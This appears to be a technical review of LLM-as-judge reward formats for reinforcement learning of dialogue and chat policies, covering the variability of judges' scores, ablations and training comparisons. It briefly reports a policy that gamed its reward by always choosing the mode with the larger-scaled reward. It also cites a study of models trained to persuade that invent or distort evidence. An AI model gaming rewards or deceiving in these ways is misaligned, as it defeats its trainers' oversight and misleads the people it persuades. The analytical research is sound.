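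The clearest test of contrast would be to add a strong or weak response to a group and see how the scores of the others change. Xie and Alanwar report that Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on search results. Chen and colleagues put relevant or irrelevant documents before fixed target documents and found contrast effects in the judge's ratings of the targets.

In Xie and Alanwar's own, larger experiment, models graded the same 2,000 items per task in different random batches of 25. An item's neighbours, its slot and the order all changed at once, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. In one example, a student's correct answer was marked correct when graded alone, partly correct in two batches and correct again in a third. For the five smaller models, a new batch changed 11 to 22% of decisions on harm and grading, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than trivial changes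 such as rewording the instruction did. For four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, a new batch changed 6 to 15% of decisions.

Accuracy hardly changed. A measure of how well the verdicts separated the human labels differed from single-item grading by −0.033 to +0.010. Individual verdicts shifted in both directions without making the whole set much better or worse, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

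On star ratings of reviews, an easier task, only 2.9 to 3.9% of decisions changed, where a decision is whether the rating falls above or below a cut-off. The written rating itself changed for 16 to 21% of reviews, and this figure is the relevant one for training because GRPO uses the written score. Xie and Alanwar show mathematically why a small influence can change a noticeable share of decisions. When the cut-off is at the median, a context that accounts for 1% of the variation in a judge's underlying score changes 4.5% of decisions, and one that accounts for 10% changes 14.4%.

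They also edited the prompts partway through a judgment to see how the rest of the batch influences each decision. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7 to 23% of decisions, and replacing the texts of the other responses in the batch changed 9 to 26%. A listwise adherence judge is exposed to both influences.

Shuffling and averaging can't remove an effect that depends on which items share the prompt. Majority votes over nine orders of each batch still left 52 to 60% of the changes between batches. This figure probably overstates the problem for GRPO. The eight replies in a candidate group always appear together, so if sharing a prompt raises or lowers all their scores equally, subtracting the mean removes the effect. Averaging over orders then removes much of the remaining variation, because order and slot accounted for most of the variation that Xie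 and Alanwar found. Neither step removes an uneven effect, such as a vivid reply that makes only the plain ones look worse.

The size of that uneven effect is unknown for strategy adherence. Xie and Alanwar's items were unrelated texts, not different replies to one prompt, and none of the other experiments described here swapped replies in a group that a judge scored against a strategy. Replies to the same prompt could affect each other's scores more, because they are easier to compare directly, or less, because a written strategy gives the judge a fixed standard.

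*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes one way to steady the scoring standard, which is to score a reference response in advance and insert it, with its score, into the prompt for every candidate. The reference can be a good response, a bad one or one of each, and each reference adds one call. This suits pointwise scoring better than listwise scoring, because it is meant to reduce drift between calls, and a uniform drift within a joint call already cancels.

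As a more drastic remedy, Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt. To save compute, the server can process the text that all the prompts share once and reuse the result. For a candidate group, that text would be the instructions, the conversation and the strategy, so one long listwise call might save little compute over eight pointwise calls. But grading responses separately would also bring back the bunched, tied scores that made single scoring inaccurate in the lander and chatbot tests.

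A judge could also be trained to give compatible answers whether it sees a response alone or alongside others. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter judge in several stages, and the last stage rewards agreement between its pointwise scores and pairwise verdicts on the same responses. The two formats agreed in 65.52% of cases after training, compared with 60.59% for the base model. This approach adds no calls during scoring, but the formats still disagree in more than a third of cases.

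Training a judge to make its single scores agree with its direct comparisons can also do harm, if it teaches the judge to ignore real differences when comparing. When Landesberg's judge gave two responses the same single score and then picked a winner in a direct comparison, the winner was usually the better one. Training for agreement therefore helps if it teaches the single scores to reflect that difference. Yang and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators more often than its base model did (76.83% against 69.63%), which suggests that the training as a whole did not reduce accuracy. They did not test listwise scoring, so it is still unknown whether a judge can learn to score eight replies together as it would score them separately.

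## What happens when the reward is removed

Training the same system with and without the strategy-following reward, called an ablation, directly tests whether the reward improves the policy. In Wang and colleagues' ablation, removing the reward lowered the policy's score for reaching the speaker's goal from 7.63 to 7.50 out of 10.

### How the benchmark scores a conversation

The benchmark is the role-playing environment that Zhou and Zhu introduced in *SOTOPIA* (2023). It has 450 tasks, 70 of which form a hard set with sharper conflicts between the two characters' goals. The trained model played one character and GPT-4o the other, and each task ran twice so that each model spoke first once.

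GPT-4o then scored the trained model's character on seven dimensions. GOAL, from 0 to 10, measures how far the character achieved its private goal. Relationship, from −5 to 5, measures whether the two characters ended up closer or further apart. The other five are believability, knowledge gained, material benefit, secrets kept and social rules followed. The overall score is the mean of all seven. It can't exceed about 6.4, because the scores for secrets and social rules can't go above 0 and Relationship can't go above 5.

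Wang and colleagues justify the use of GPT-4o by citing studies in which its ratings correlated well with people's. But in one of those studies, *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 overestimated a 7-billion-parameter model trained on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly for goal completion. On the hard tasks, GPT-4 gave the model an average GOAL score of 5.71, while human raters gave it 4.29. For an agent based on GPT-4 itself, the scores were 5.89 and 5.25, so the overestimate was more than twice as large for the trained model.

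The strategy-following system is less exposed to this problem because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the responses in training and GPT-4o scored them only in testing. But the policy was first trained to imitate examples written by GPT-4o, and the two judges may score the same qualities highly.

### Removing one reward at a time

| Version | GOAL | Relationship | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7.63 | 3.40 | 3.69 |
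| Without strategy-following reward | 7.50 | 3.32 | 3.51 |
| Without goal-completion reward | 7.21 | 3.39 | 3.30 |
| Without non-repetition reward | 7.59 | 3.37 | 3.53 |
| Without predicted outcome of the strategy | 7.20 | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Without completeness of the strategy | 7.41 | 3.27 | 3.44 |
| Without trial of the strategy | 7.25 | 3.10 | 3.51 |

The ablation presumably used the hard set, because the full system's scores are close to its results on that set elsewhere in the paper (7.65 and 3.71). Every removal lowered every score. Removing the strategy-following reward lowered GOAL less than any other removal except that of the non-repetition reward. GOAL fell by 0.42 points without the goal-completion reward, more than three times as much as without the strategy-following reward, and by 0.43 without the judge's forecast of each strategy's outcome. The system gained more from rewards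 for writing good strategies than from the reward for following them.

The overall score fell by 0.18, which is more than GOAL and relationship can explain. The overall score is the mean of seven scores, so their sum fell by about 1.26 points. GOAL lost 0.13 and relationship 0.08, leaving about 1.05 points spread over the other five dimensions, but the ablation table omits their scores, so it doesn't show where that loss occurred. The loss could fit the reward's purpose, since many strategies tell the speaker to protect privacy or avoid conflict. However, removing the non-repetition reward also leaves about 1.05 points unexplained, and that reward has nothing to do with privacy.

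It is also unclear what replaced the reward. The variance gate normally sends some groups to adherence scoring. If those groups received the goal-completion reward instead, the ablation compared adherence scores with noisy goal scores. If they received no reward, or only the repetition factor, the ablation compared adherence scores with a much weaker baseline.

### Is 0.13 more than noise?

Wang and colleagues describe their main results as averages over four runs, significant at p < 0.05, but they report no spread for the ablation, so the observed gap could be noise. Suppose each version held 140 conversations, two for each hard task, and the GOAL scores of single conversations had a standard deviation of 2. The difference between two versions would then have a standard error of about 0.24, nearly twice the observed gap. Four times as many conversations would halve the standard error to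 0.12, and comparing the versions task by task would reduce it further. Neither change would account for variation between training runs, which can end with different policies even when the settings are identical.

The full system scored 7.65 and 7.63 on the hard set, so the evaluation may be steadier than my assumption implies. But this is only one pair of scores, and both may come from the same trained model.

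Removing the strategy-following reward changed GOAL on the hard set by less than a minor adjustment to AMPO did. AMPO is the earlier method from which the system takes its data recipe. When Wang, Li and colleagues reduced AMPO's target answer length from 250 to 200, its score rose from 7.85 to 8.00.

AMPO's hard-set GOAL score was 7.85 with GPT-4o as the evaluator, 7.31 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.58 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its lead over ordinary GRPO was 0.41, 0.31 and 0.14, respectively. A gap of 0.13 under one evaluator could therefore easily shrink or grow under another.

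I read the ablation as weak evidence that the reward helps. All three scores point in the same direction, but they come from the same conversations and probably from one training run per version, so they aren't independent.

### Training one stage or both

Wang and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to the two stages separately. All the versions below start from the model trained by imitation.

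| Reinforcement learning | GOAL, all tasks | GOAL, hard set | Overall, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 8.27 | 7.11 | 3.52 |
| Response stage only | 8.48 | 7.20 | 3.54 |
| Strategy stage only | 8.63 | 7.45 | 3.56 |
| Both stages, goal completion as the only reward | 8.56 | 7.23 | 3.50 |
| Both stages, full system | 8.78 | 7.65 | 3.71 |

On the hard set, training only the responses raised GOAL by 0.09, while training only the strategies raised it by 0.34. Wang and colleagues suggest that a fixed strategy leaves little room to improve the response, and that better responses don't help much when the strategies are mediocre.

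On the hard set, response training added 0.20 when the strategies were also trained, but only 0.09 when they weren't. This is consistent with Dayan and Hinton's argument for rewarding obedience, since following orders well helps more when the orders are better. But the pattern reverses on the full set of tasks, where response training added 0.15 with strategy training and 0.21 without it. The response stage also uses the goal-completion and non-repetition rewards, so none of these gains can be attributed to the adherence reward alone.

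In the ablation, the system scored 7.21 without the goal-completion reward, below the 7.45 of the version that didn't train responses. If the ablation removed that reward only from the response stage, then training responses on adherence and non-repetition alone was worse than not training them.

On the hard set, the full system scored 0.42 higher on GOAL than the version rewarded only for goal completion. The paper's text gives this gain as 0.21, which is the difference in the overall score. The 0.42 gain is weak evidence of the adherence reward's effect, because the full system also rewards strategies for their predicted outcome and completeness, which the simpler version doesn't.

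Among systems from other papers, AMPO comes closest to the new system, with a GOAL score of 7.50 on the hard set. Its row in the table matches the one that Wang, Li and colleagues published, so the comparison probably reuses their figures. The new system also scores 7.50 without the strategy-following reward, so the full system's lead over AMPO is about as large, and about as uncertain, as the effect of that reward.

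### Choosing when to reward adherence

The case for sometimes ignoring the goal score is that useful remarks don't always advance the goal directly. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sotopia-RL* that rewarding only goal progress at every turn neglects remarks that build rapport or keep a conversation going. Their system also rewards maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar distinction as an alternative to the variance gate. They divided turns into a goal-oriented mode, such as giving information or asking questions, and a social-oriented mode, such as greetings, thanks and apologies. Goal-oriented turns earned the goal-completion reward, and social-oriented turns earned the strategy-following reward. In one version, the policy predicted the mode after writing its strategy. In another, GPT-4o labelled the mode of every training turn beforehand.

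| How the system chose the reward | GOAL, all tasks | GOAL, hard set | Overall, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no reward | 8.27 | 7.11 | 3.52 |
| Policy predicts the mode | 8.10 | 7.05 | 3.24 |
| GPT-4o labels the mode | 8.35 | 7.18 | 3.52 |
| Variance gate | 8.78 | 7.65 | 3.71 |

When the policy predicted the mode, it chose the social-oriented mode every time after about 50 training steps, so it always received the strategy-following reward. It ended below the imitation baseline on every score. Wang and colleagues say the likely cause is reward scaling. Adherence scores go up to 5 and goal-completion rewards only up to 1, so a policy that can choose its own reward can get a larger one by choosing adherence.

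That explanation is incomplete, because in GRPO the larger scale matters only if outputs with different modes are compared in the same group. Eight responses to one strategy would all share its predicted mode. The eight strategies could differ in mode, but the paper describes their rewards as independent of the routing. Unless this version rewarded strategies differently, the scale alone shouldn't have favoured one mode. Repeating the run with both rewards on a 0–1 scale would show whether the difference in scale caused the collapse.

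Fixed labels from GPT-4o avoided the collapse but barely improved on imitation. Wang and colleagues blame the rigid division into two modes, which doesn't fit utterances that do both, such as a greeting that advances a goal or a request for information that is also an apology.

Raising the gate's threshold θ sends more groups to the strategy-following reward, and at θ = 5 nearly all groups receive it. GOAL on the hard set was best at θ = 0.3 and fell steadily as θ rose. Like the ablation and the collapsed run, this suggests that adherence works as a supplement to goal completion but works poorly as a replacement.

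These results call for caution because the measure in all these tests is GOAL, and the goal-completion reward is another model's estimate of nearly the same thing, so the benchmark favours it. A policy at θ = 5 might follow its strategies faithfully and still score lower. The sweep also used the hard test set itself, so part of the advantage at 0.3 may be luck. If five thresholds were equally good and training runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of the five would beat their average by about 0.12.

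### The same email, promised again

The paper illustrates the reward's effect with two conversations between Rafael and Oliver. Rafael thinks they may be distant relatives, and Oliver is wary of sharing personal information. According to the paper's summary, Rafael settles on a concrete plan when trained with the reward, but keeps repeating a promise to send an email when trained without it.

The transcripts show a smaller difference. With the reward, Rafael says at turn 4 that he will prepare an email with a brief outline of the ancestors and dates. He spends his five remaining turns promising to send it or describing how limited its contents will be. The summary's criticism of the conversation without the reward is that no new evidence is exchanged in 16 turns, but the conversation with the reward is just as long, and Rafael never names an ancestor in it either.

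Some differences do favour the reward. With the reward, Rafael's wording is less repetitive and less gushing, and he pays closer attention to Oliver's concern for privacy. Oliver also says what he will do if the records don't match. But the two agree on a deadline only in the conversation without the reward, and the paper leaves out turns 4 to 7 of that conversation, so a full comparison isn't possible.

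A larger omission is that neither transcript includes the strategies, so a reader can't check the paper's claim that the reward keeps Rafael's replies consistent with his plan. If the strategy at turn 10 was to reassure Oliver about the email again, Rafael followed it and the strategy was at fault.

The paper's summaries are not always reliable. In the pair of conversations that illustrates the goal-completion reward, a character named Isabella wants to know whether her compliments are excessive. According to the summary, the conversation without the reward ends with her question unresolved. But in that conversation's full transcript, she asks at turn 17 and gets a clear answer at turn 18. The conversation with the reward ends on her unanswered question.

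### What the experiments didn't measure

None of the versions scored adherence pointwise, so the ablation tests whether rewarding adherence helps, but not whether having the judge read eight responses in one call helps. The drop of 0.13 might have been the same, or larger, if the judge had scored each response separately with the same instructions.

Wang and colleagues also did not measure whether the trained policy follows strategies more closely. They tested mixed pairs, in which one model wrote the strategy and another wrote the reply, and report that their trained model was the best in both roles. This test comes close to isolating the skill of following another model's strategy, but they again used GOAL as the measure.

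Three linguistics graduate students compared strategies and responses from three models for 50 dialogue contexts from the hard set and jointly picked the best model. They most often preferred the model whose two stages were trained together over the two models whose stages were trained one after the other. All three models were trained with the strategy-following reward, so the comparison doesn't measure the reward's effect. The students also chose the best response, which isn't necessarily the one most faithful to the strategy. Because they judged jointly, we don't know how often they would have disagreed.

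Both judge models date from 2024, and a better one could make the reward more or less valuable. Less noisy goal scores would separate more responses correctly, so adherence scores would add less. But a better judge might also score adherence more accurately, which would make the reward more valuable.

One missing test would need no new training. Researchers could give the policies trained with and without the reward the same strategies, then ask people who don't know which policy wrote which reply to mark the strategy elements each reply carries out. Wang, Li and colleagues used a comparable design for AMPO, in which three annotators independently compared whole conversations from different systems.

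## Training runs that compare reward formats

Testing whether joint judging makes a better reward requires training the same policy several times and changing only the reward format. Wang and colleagues didn't do this. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Voting with the Graph*, where they trained policies on pointwise, listwise and pairwise rewards from one judge model, using the same requests and training code.

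Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with GSPO, another algorithm that compares the responses in a group. Qwen3-32B judged responses to 1,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers trained each version five times with different random seeds, so the results show how much runs vary. They describe their groups as having at most eight responses, but a second comparison, described as using 16 responses per request, reports exactly the same results for their method as the main comparison. This makes the group size unclear.

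### From verdicts to rewards

| Version | What the judge returns | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | a score from 1 to 10 for each response | the score itself |
| Listwise | an order from best to worst | evenly spaced values from 1 to −1 |
| Win rate | a winner or a tie for every pair | the share of comparisons won |
| Elo | a winner or a tie for every pair | a chess-style rating, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1 |
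| Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR) | a winner or a tie for every pair | wins minus losses, after deleting verdicts that contradict an overall order |

The listwise version tests ranking, not scoring. Its prompt tells the judge to avoid ties unless responses are truly identical, and the answer format, a list of letters, has no way to express one. The reward for a response is

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{2p_i}{k-1}$$

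where p_i is its place in the order, counting from 0. In a group of eight, the rewards are about 0.29 apart. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are always 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22, and the same four values with a minus sign. As with GOPO's rank-based advantages, the spacing is the same whether the responses differ greatly or not at all.

A judge could also name only the best response, which Li and colleagues treat as a special case of listwise judging. If the chosen response received a reward of 1 and the others 0, it would always get the largest possible advantage, 2.65, even when the judge was wrong.

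### Preferences that go in a circle

A pairwise judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When Liu and colleagues gave judges sets of four responses, such cycles appeared in 5.0% of sets with GPT-5.2 and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that returns scores or a single order can't produce a cycle, which makes its random errors harder to see but doesn't make it more reliable.

TCR uses cycles to find verdicts that are probably wrong. It first ranks the responses. Any response that no remaining response beats goes to the front, and any response that beats none of them goes to the back. If there is no such response, the one with the most wins minus losses goes next. TCR then deletes every verdict in which a lower-ranked response beat a higher-ranked one, and counts each response's wins minus losses in the remaining verdicts.

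Liu and colleagues give an example with five responses in which every verdict fits the order A, B, C, D, E except one, in which E beats B.

| Response | Wins | Wins minus losses | After deleting "E beat B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +4 | +4 |
| B | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| E | 1 | −2 | −3 |

With win rates, B ties with C and D ties with E. Deleting the odd verdict separates both pairs.

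TCR works when the wrong verdict can be identified from the other verdicts. In simulated groups of 8 to 12 responses, where each verdict had an independent 70–90% chance of being right, 85% of the verdicts that TCR deleted were errors. For groups of eight, the figure was 76%. But if the only evidence is that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, there is no way to tell which verdict is wrong, and TCR still deletes one, which turns a three-way tie into a ranking.

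TCR also can't detect a consistent bias. If a judge always picks the first response in a pair, and the code always puts the earlier sample first, the verdicts will rank the responses in the order they were sampled, with no cycles. Another limit, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that some cycles may be genuine, because a judge may reasonably weigh qualities such as accuracy and creativity differently from pair to pair.

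### What the policies learned

GPT-4.1 judged the trained policies on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, and MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged them on WritingBench. The table gives averages over the five runs, with the standard deviation between runs for Arena-Hard.

| Policy and reward | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | WritingBench |
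|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B, before training** | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 7.31 | 6.74 | 7.95 |
| Pointwise | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 7.93 | 7.39 | 8.12 |
| Listwise | 49.4 ± 1.2 | 7.33 | 7.44 | 8.24 |
| Win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 7.58 | 7.10 | 8.44 |
| Elo | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 7.87 | 6.79 | 8.32 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 8.06 | 7.54 | 8.56 |
| **Qwen3-8B, before training** | 49.2 ± 0.6 | 6.58 | 5.64 | 7.65 |
| Pointwise | 50.2 ± 1.1 | 7.32 | 6.43 | 7.86 |
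| Listwise | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 7.38 | 6.61 | 8.11 |
| Win rate | 51.9 ± 0.8 | 6.89 | 6.66 | 8.39 |
| Elo | 50.9 ± 1.5 | 7.31 | 6.63 | 8.19 |
| TCR | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 7.46 | 6.79 | 8.37 |

Listwise rewards beat pointwise rewards on Arena-Hard by 1.0 points with the larger policy and 0.6 with the smaller one. With five runs each, these differences have standard errors of about 0.6 to 0.7, so either could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for writing. On WritingBench, listwise rewards led by 0.12 and 0.25, or about three and ten standard errors, and on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard they led by 2.6 and 2.2 points. Pointwise rewards were slightly ahead on code with both policies, but social dialogue is probably closer to writing than to code.

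The clearest result in favour of scoring responses separately (pointwise) is the larger policy's first-turn score on MT-Bench. Pointwise rewards raised it from 7.31 to 7.93, while listwise rewards left it almost unchanged at 7.33. The gap between the two formats is about eight standard errors, but with the smaller policy, listwise rewards were slightly ahead.

Win-rate rewards beat listwise ones on Arena-Hard and WritingBench with both policies, but they needed many more calls. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 calls, and the judge reads each response seven times, as it would in seven listwise calls. Liu and colleagues didn't test a listwise judge that averages scores over seven orderings of the responses, so part of the pairwise advantage may come from the repeated reading.

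### How much of the gap comes from format?

Liu and colleagues also trained the larger policy with HodgeRank, a method that gives each response a score so that the differences between scores match the pairwise verdicts as closely as possible. When the judge has compared every pair and a tie counts as zero, the solution is simple:

$$s_i = \frac{\text{wins}_i - \text{losses}_i}{k}$$

The HodgeRank reward is a shifted and rescaled win rate, with ties counted as half a win. GRPO's advantages don't depend on shift or scale, so the two rewards should give identical advantages. Yet HodgeRank scored 52.5 on Arena-Hard and the win rate scored 51.6. Unless the code treated ties differently in the two versions, this 0.9-point gap is due to chance. The gap is nearly as large as the listwise lead over pointwise on that benchmark, and more than half of TCR's lead over the win rate. Deleting a random verdict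 from each cycle scored 51.6, the same as leaving the cycles in.

The judge's instructions also differed between the reward formats. The main pairwise prompt ranks five criteria, with factual accuracy first and adherence to the requested format second. The listwise prompt has four, starting with safety. In a test with the larger policy, Liu and colleagues tried other pairwise prompts, two of which use the same four criteria as the listwise prompt.

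| Pairwise prompt | Judge's benchmark accuracy | Sets with a cycle | Arena-Hard with win-rate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt, run again | 85.7% | 6.7% | 50.6 ± 1.5 |
| Listwise criteria, "pick a winner" | 82.0% | 5.7% | 50.2 ± 1.1 |
| Listwise criteria, "if in doubt, call a tie" | 76.8% | 2.3% | 51.6 ± 0.9 |

Pairwise judging led listwise ranking by only 0.8 points with the same criteria and pressure to pick a winner, and by 2.2 points with the more cautious prompt. The main prompt scored a point lower here than in the main results, which again suggests that differences of about a point are unreliable.

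The cautious prompt had the lowest accuracy of the three on the judge benchmark but produced the best policy. The difference between it and the "pick a winner" prompt is about two standard errors, which is suggestive at most. If the result holds, a judge that reports when it can't separate two responses may be a better source of rewards than one that always guesses. That would favour listwise scoring, which allows ties, over the forced ranking in this experiment.

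This is the best available comparison of formats in training, because it kept the policy, judge model, requests and algorithm the same. It still doesn't fully isolate format, and it has no version in which the judge scores the whole group jointly.

### Joint scores from a reward model, or from the policy itself

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, trained policies on joint scores, starting from Qwen2.5-7B and sampling eight responses per prompt. For open-ended requests, they compared three sources of reward: a conventional reward model that scores a single response, a generative reward model that reads several responses together and writes a score for each, and the policy itself. In the last of these, the URPO method, the policy reads its eight responses in one prompt and writes eight scores, which become the GRPO rewards without conversion.

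The table shows results from the base model and from a version that was first trained on example answers. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judges the quality of answers to general requests. The mathematics column averages several benchmarks. In every version, a program checked the answers to the mathematics problems used in training, so the reward model affected mathematics only indirectly.

| Reward for open-ended requests | AlpacaEval, from base model | AlpacaEval, after examples | Mathematics, from base model | Mathematics, after examples |
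|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 41.61 | 14.53 | 24.73 | 26.57 |
| Pointwise reward model | 36.40 | 28.32 | 32.08 | 30.34 |
| Listwise reward model | 42.24 | 39.38 | 32.66 | 31.64 |
| The policy's own listwise scores | 44.84 | 42.36 | 35.66 | 31.83 |

Training with the listwise reward model beat training with the pointwise one by 5.8 and 11.1 points on AlpacaEval, far more than the gaps in the experiment with five seeds. But the two reward models are of different kinds, and the listwise one also scored higher on RewardBench (83.55 against 79.68). Its RewardBench lead came largely from safety questions, while the pointwise one did better on difficult chat. Training on the pointwise rewards left the base model worse on AlpacaEval than before, so that reward model may simply have been poor. Lu and colleagues give no spread between runs. The result is encouraging for joint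 scoring, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from scoring the responses together.

URPO and the listwise reward model both score the responses jointly, so the format doesn't explain URPO's lead. They differ in that URPO uses the policy itself as the judge. This saves the memory a second model would need, but it removes the separation that Wang and colleagues wanted when they chose a different model as their judge. As a safeguard, URPO trains the policy on human and AI preference data at the same time. The policy scores a list whose correct order is known, and its reward is Kendall's τ between its order and the correct one. Without the preference data, its score on RewardBench fell to 62.39.

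This reward discourages ties. When two responses differ in quality, the judge gets +1 for the right order, −1 for the wrong order and 0 for a tie, so guessing scores better on average than a tie if the judge has a better than even chance of being right. When two responses are equally good, every answer gets 0, so the judge is never rewarded for recognising a tie. That would be a weakness for scoring strategy adherence, because a well-trained policy may often write eight replies that all deserve a 5.

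Lu and colleagues also credit URPO with producing a better judge than the dedicated reward model, at 85.15 on RewardBench. The version with that result trained without open-ended requests, so it never learned from the scores it gave its own responses. A version that did learn from those scores, but trained without reasoning problems, reached 84.70. Both beat the listwise reward model, but the comparison doesn't show that judging its own responses made the policy a better judge.

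### Joint scoring as a ready-made tool

OpenPipe's *RULER* lets developers use joint scores without building their own scoring system. It sends a group of trajectories (records of what an agent did during a task) to a judge model in one prompt. The judge writes a short explanation and a score from 0 to 1 for each trajectory, and GRPO uses the scores directly. Developers can replace the default instructions with other criteria, which could include following a strategy.

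OpenPipe argues in its documentation that relative scoring is easier for a judge than absolute scoring, and that only relative rankings matter to GRPO. The second claim is slightly wrong, because the gaps between scores matter too. In OpenPipe's example, three responses to a request for a joke score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so the middle one has an advantage of zero. If the middle one had scored 0.8, the ranking would be the same but its advantage would be +0.56.

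OpenPipe, which developed RULER, reports that models trained with it slightly outperformed models trained with hand-crafted rewards on three of four tasks. The comparison didn't include a pointwise judge, so it provides no evidence about whether joint or pointwise scoring works better. It does suggest that joint scores can work as a training reward.

The documentation recommends groups of four to eight because very large groups can confuse the judge, but it also suggests larger groups as a remedy for inconsistent rankings. Liu and colleagues varied the group size from four to seven in pairwise training, and results peaked at six. A pairwise judge never has to read more than two responses at once, so a smaller group may suit the training algorithm as well as the judge, at least with their settings.

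Judge failures also have different effects in joint and separate scoring. In RULER's recommended setup, the training loop discards the whole group if the judge call fails. In the pointwise version that Liu and colleagues tested, a response received a 5 if the code couldn't read its score. Discarding a group wastes eight responses, but a default 5 among seven 8s would give one response the largest possible penalty because of the judge's formatting error.

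Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, also use comparative judgments of several responses as rewards. They first train a language model as a judge on problems with checkable answers, then train a policy on its judgments. On mathematics, physics and instruction following, they report better results than with conventional reward models or rule-based checkers. Conventional reward models don't write out reasoning, so this comparison too changes more than the format. The results also point to the judge's training as a priority, since a judge trained on the policy's own responses did better than one that relied on a prompt alone, even when the prompted judge was the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

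### Scoring against a written principle

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge most similar to Wang and colleagues' adherence judge. Its input is a prompt, several responses and a principle such as "Favor responses using clear, concise language without any jargons." In one call, the judge reasons in writing, scores each response from 1 to 5 for adherence to the principle, and then ranks the responses from best to worst. Responses with the same score must still have different ranks, so a developer can choose whether the reward allows ties.

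Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for this task. Its training reward penalises swapping a 5 and a 2 more than swapping a 2 and a 1, and gives partial credit for a nearly correct score. This suits GRPO, which uses the gaps between scores as well as their order. On a benchmark of 50 principles not used in training, the trained model ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% before training and 82.5% for GPT-4.1.

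When Yu and colleagues converted the training lists into pairs, the judge's accuracy fell to 73.2%. This experiment compares formats for training a judge, so it provides no direct evidence about policies. The reference answers may also favour the listwise version because they came from four large models that each scored and ranked whole lists, although two people then checked every answer and only those that both accepted were kept.

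They trained one policy, Qwen3-8B, with the finished judge, using 2,000 prompts and a single principle that told it to refuse harmful requests gently, suggest alternatives and avoid refusing safe ones. For comparison, they trained the same model with a Skywork reward model, which scores one response at a time. The policy trained on the principle refused slightly fewer safe requests, gave more constructive refusals and wrote better answers according to GPT-4.1. The two reward models also differ in training and in how they represent the desired behaviour, so the result is better evidence for giving the judge an explicit principle than for scoring responses jointly.

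The wording of the principle also mattered. On a difficult set of examples where wrong answers were longer and better formatted than right ones, asking for accurate and detailed responses could work worse than the vague "Good responses are preferred." Results improved when the principle put accuracy first and specified how to apply the other criteria. The strategy for Sophia lists five things to do without indicating which matters most. A judge might score adherence more reliably if it did.

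Yu and colleagues also mention the argument that pointwise reward models provide a stronger training signal because their rewards vary more. GRPO largely removes this benefit when it divides by the standard deviation. In the paper's benchmark, the Skywork model had by far the highest score variance, 123 compared with 1.46 for the listwise judge, but ordered only 63.0% of pairs correctly.

### What each format costs

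The number of calls is easy to count, but their length matters too. Let C be the number of tokens in the text that every call repeats, such as the instructions, the conversation and the strategy, and let R be the length of one response. Judging k responses then requires reading

$$k(C + R) \text{ tokens pointwise}, \quad \frac{k(k-1)}{2}(C + 2R) \text{ pairwise}, \quad C + kR \text{ listwise}$$

The table applies this to two invented cases with eight responses.

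| Case | Pointwise | Pairwise, one order | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies in a long conversation (C = 1,500, R = 60) | 12,480 | 45,360 | 1,980 |
| Long answers to a short request (C = 500, R = 1,000) | 12,000 | 70,000 | 8,500 |

A listwise judge reads less than a sixth as much text as a pointwise judge in the dialogue case, but over two thirds as much when the answers are long. If the server reuses its processing of the shared text, the pointwise totals fall to the listwise totals. Writing out the judge's reasons adds computation in every format, with eight sets each for pointwise and listwise judging and 28 for pairwise.

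In Wang and colleagues' system, switching from listwise to pointwise adherence scores, with each of the eight responses scored separately, would raise the number of judge calls per starting point modestly, from 27 to 34, because most of the calls go to the other rewards. Comparing every pair of responses would raise it to 54, or to 82 if each pair were judged in both orders.

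## Does a high score mean the strategy was followed?

Training raises the judge's scores whether or not they measure adherence to the strategy. A 5 should mean that a person who read the strategy and the response would agree that the response carried it out. Researchers can test this by having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. But training shifts the policy's responses towards whatever the judge scores highly, so agreement with people may become poor by the end of training even if it was good at the start.

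### Checking strategy judgments by hand

Wang and colleagues had students choose the best strategies and responses, which doesn't show whether the students would have given the same adherence scores as the judge. A study of persuasion comes closer. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor has a fixed set of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by another model, that the defendant is guilty. A judge model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then checks the prosecutor's arguments for each of 11 misaligned strategies, such as inventing evidence, distorting it or dictating the juror's verdict.

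PhD students in computer science reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 of these games. They agreed with 95% of the verdicts, and Cohen's kappa was 0.81. Kappa corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance given each rater's overall rates of "yes" and "no". The correction matters when most answers are "no". If a strategy appeared in 10% of games, a judge that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

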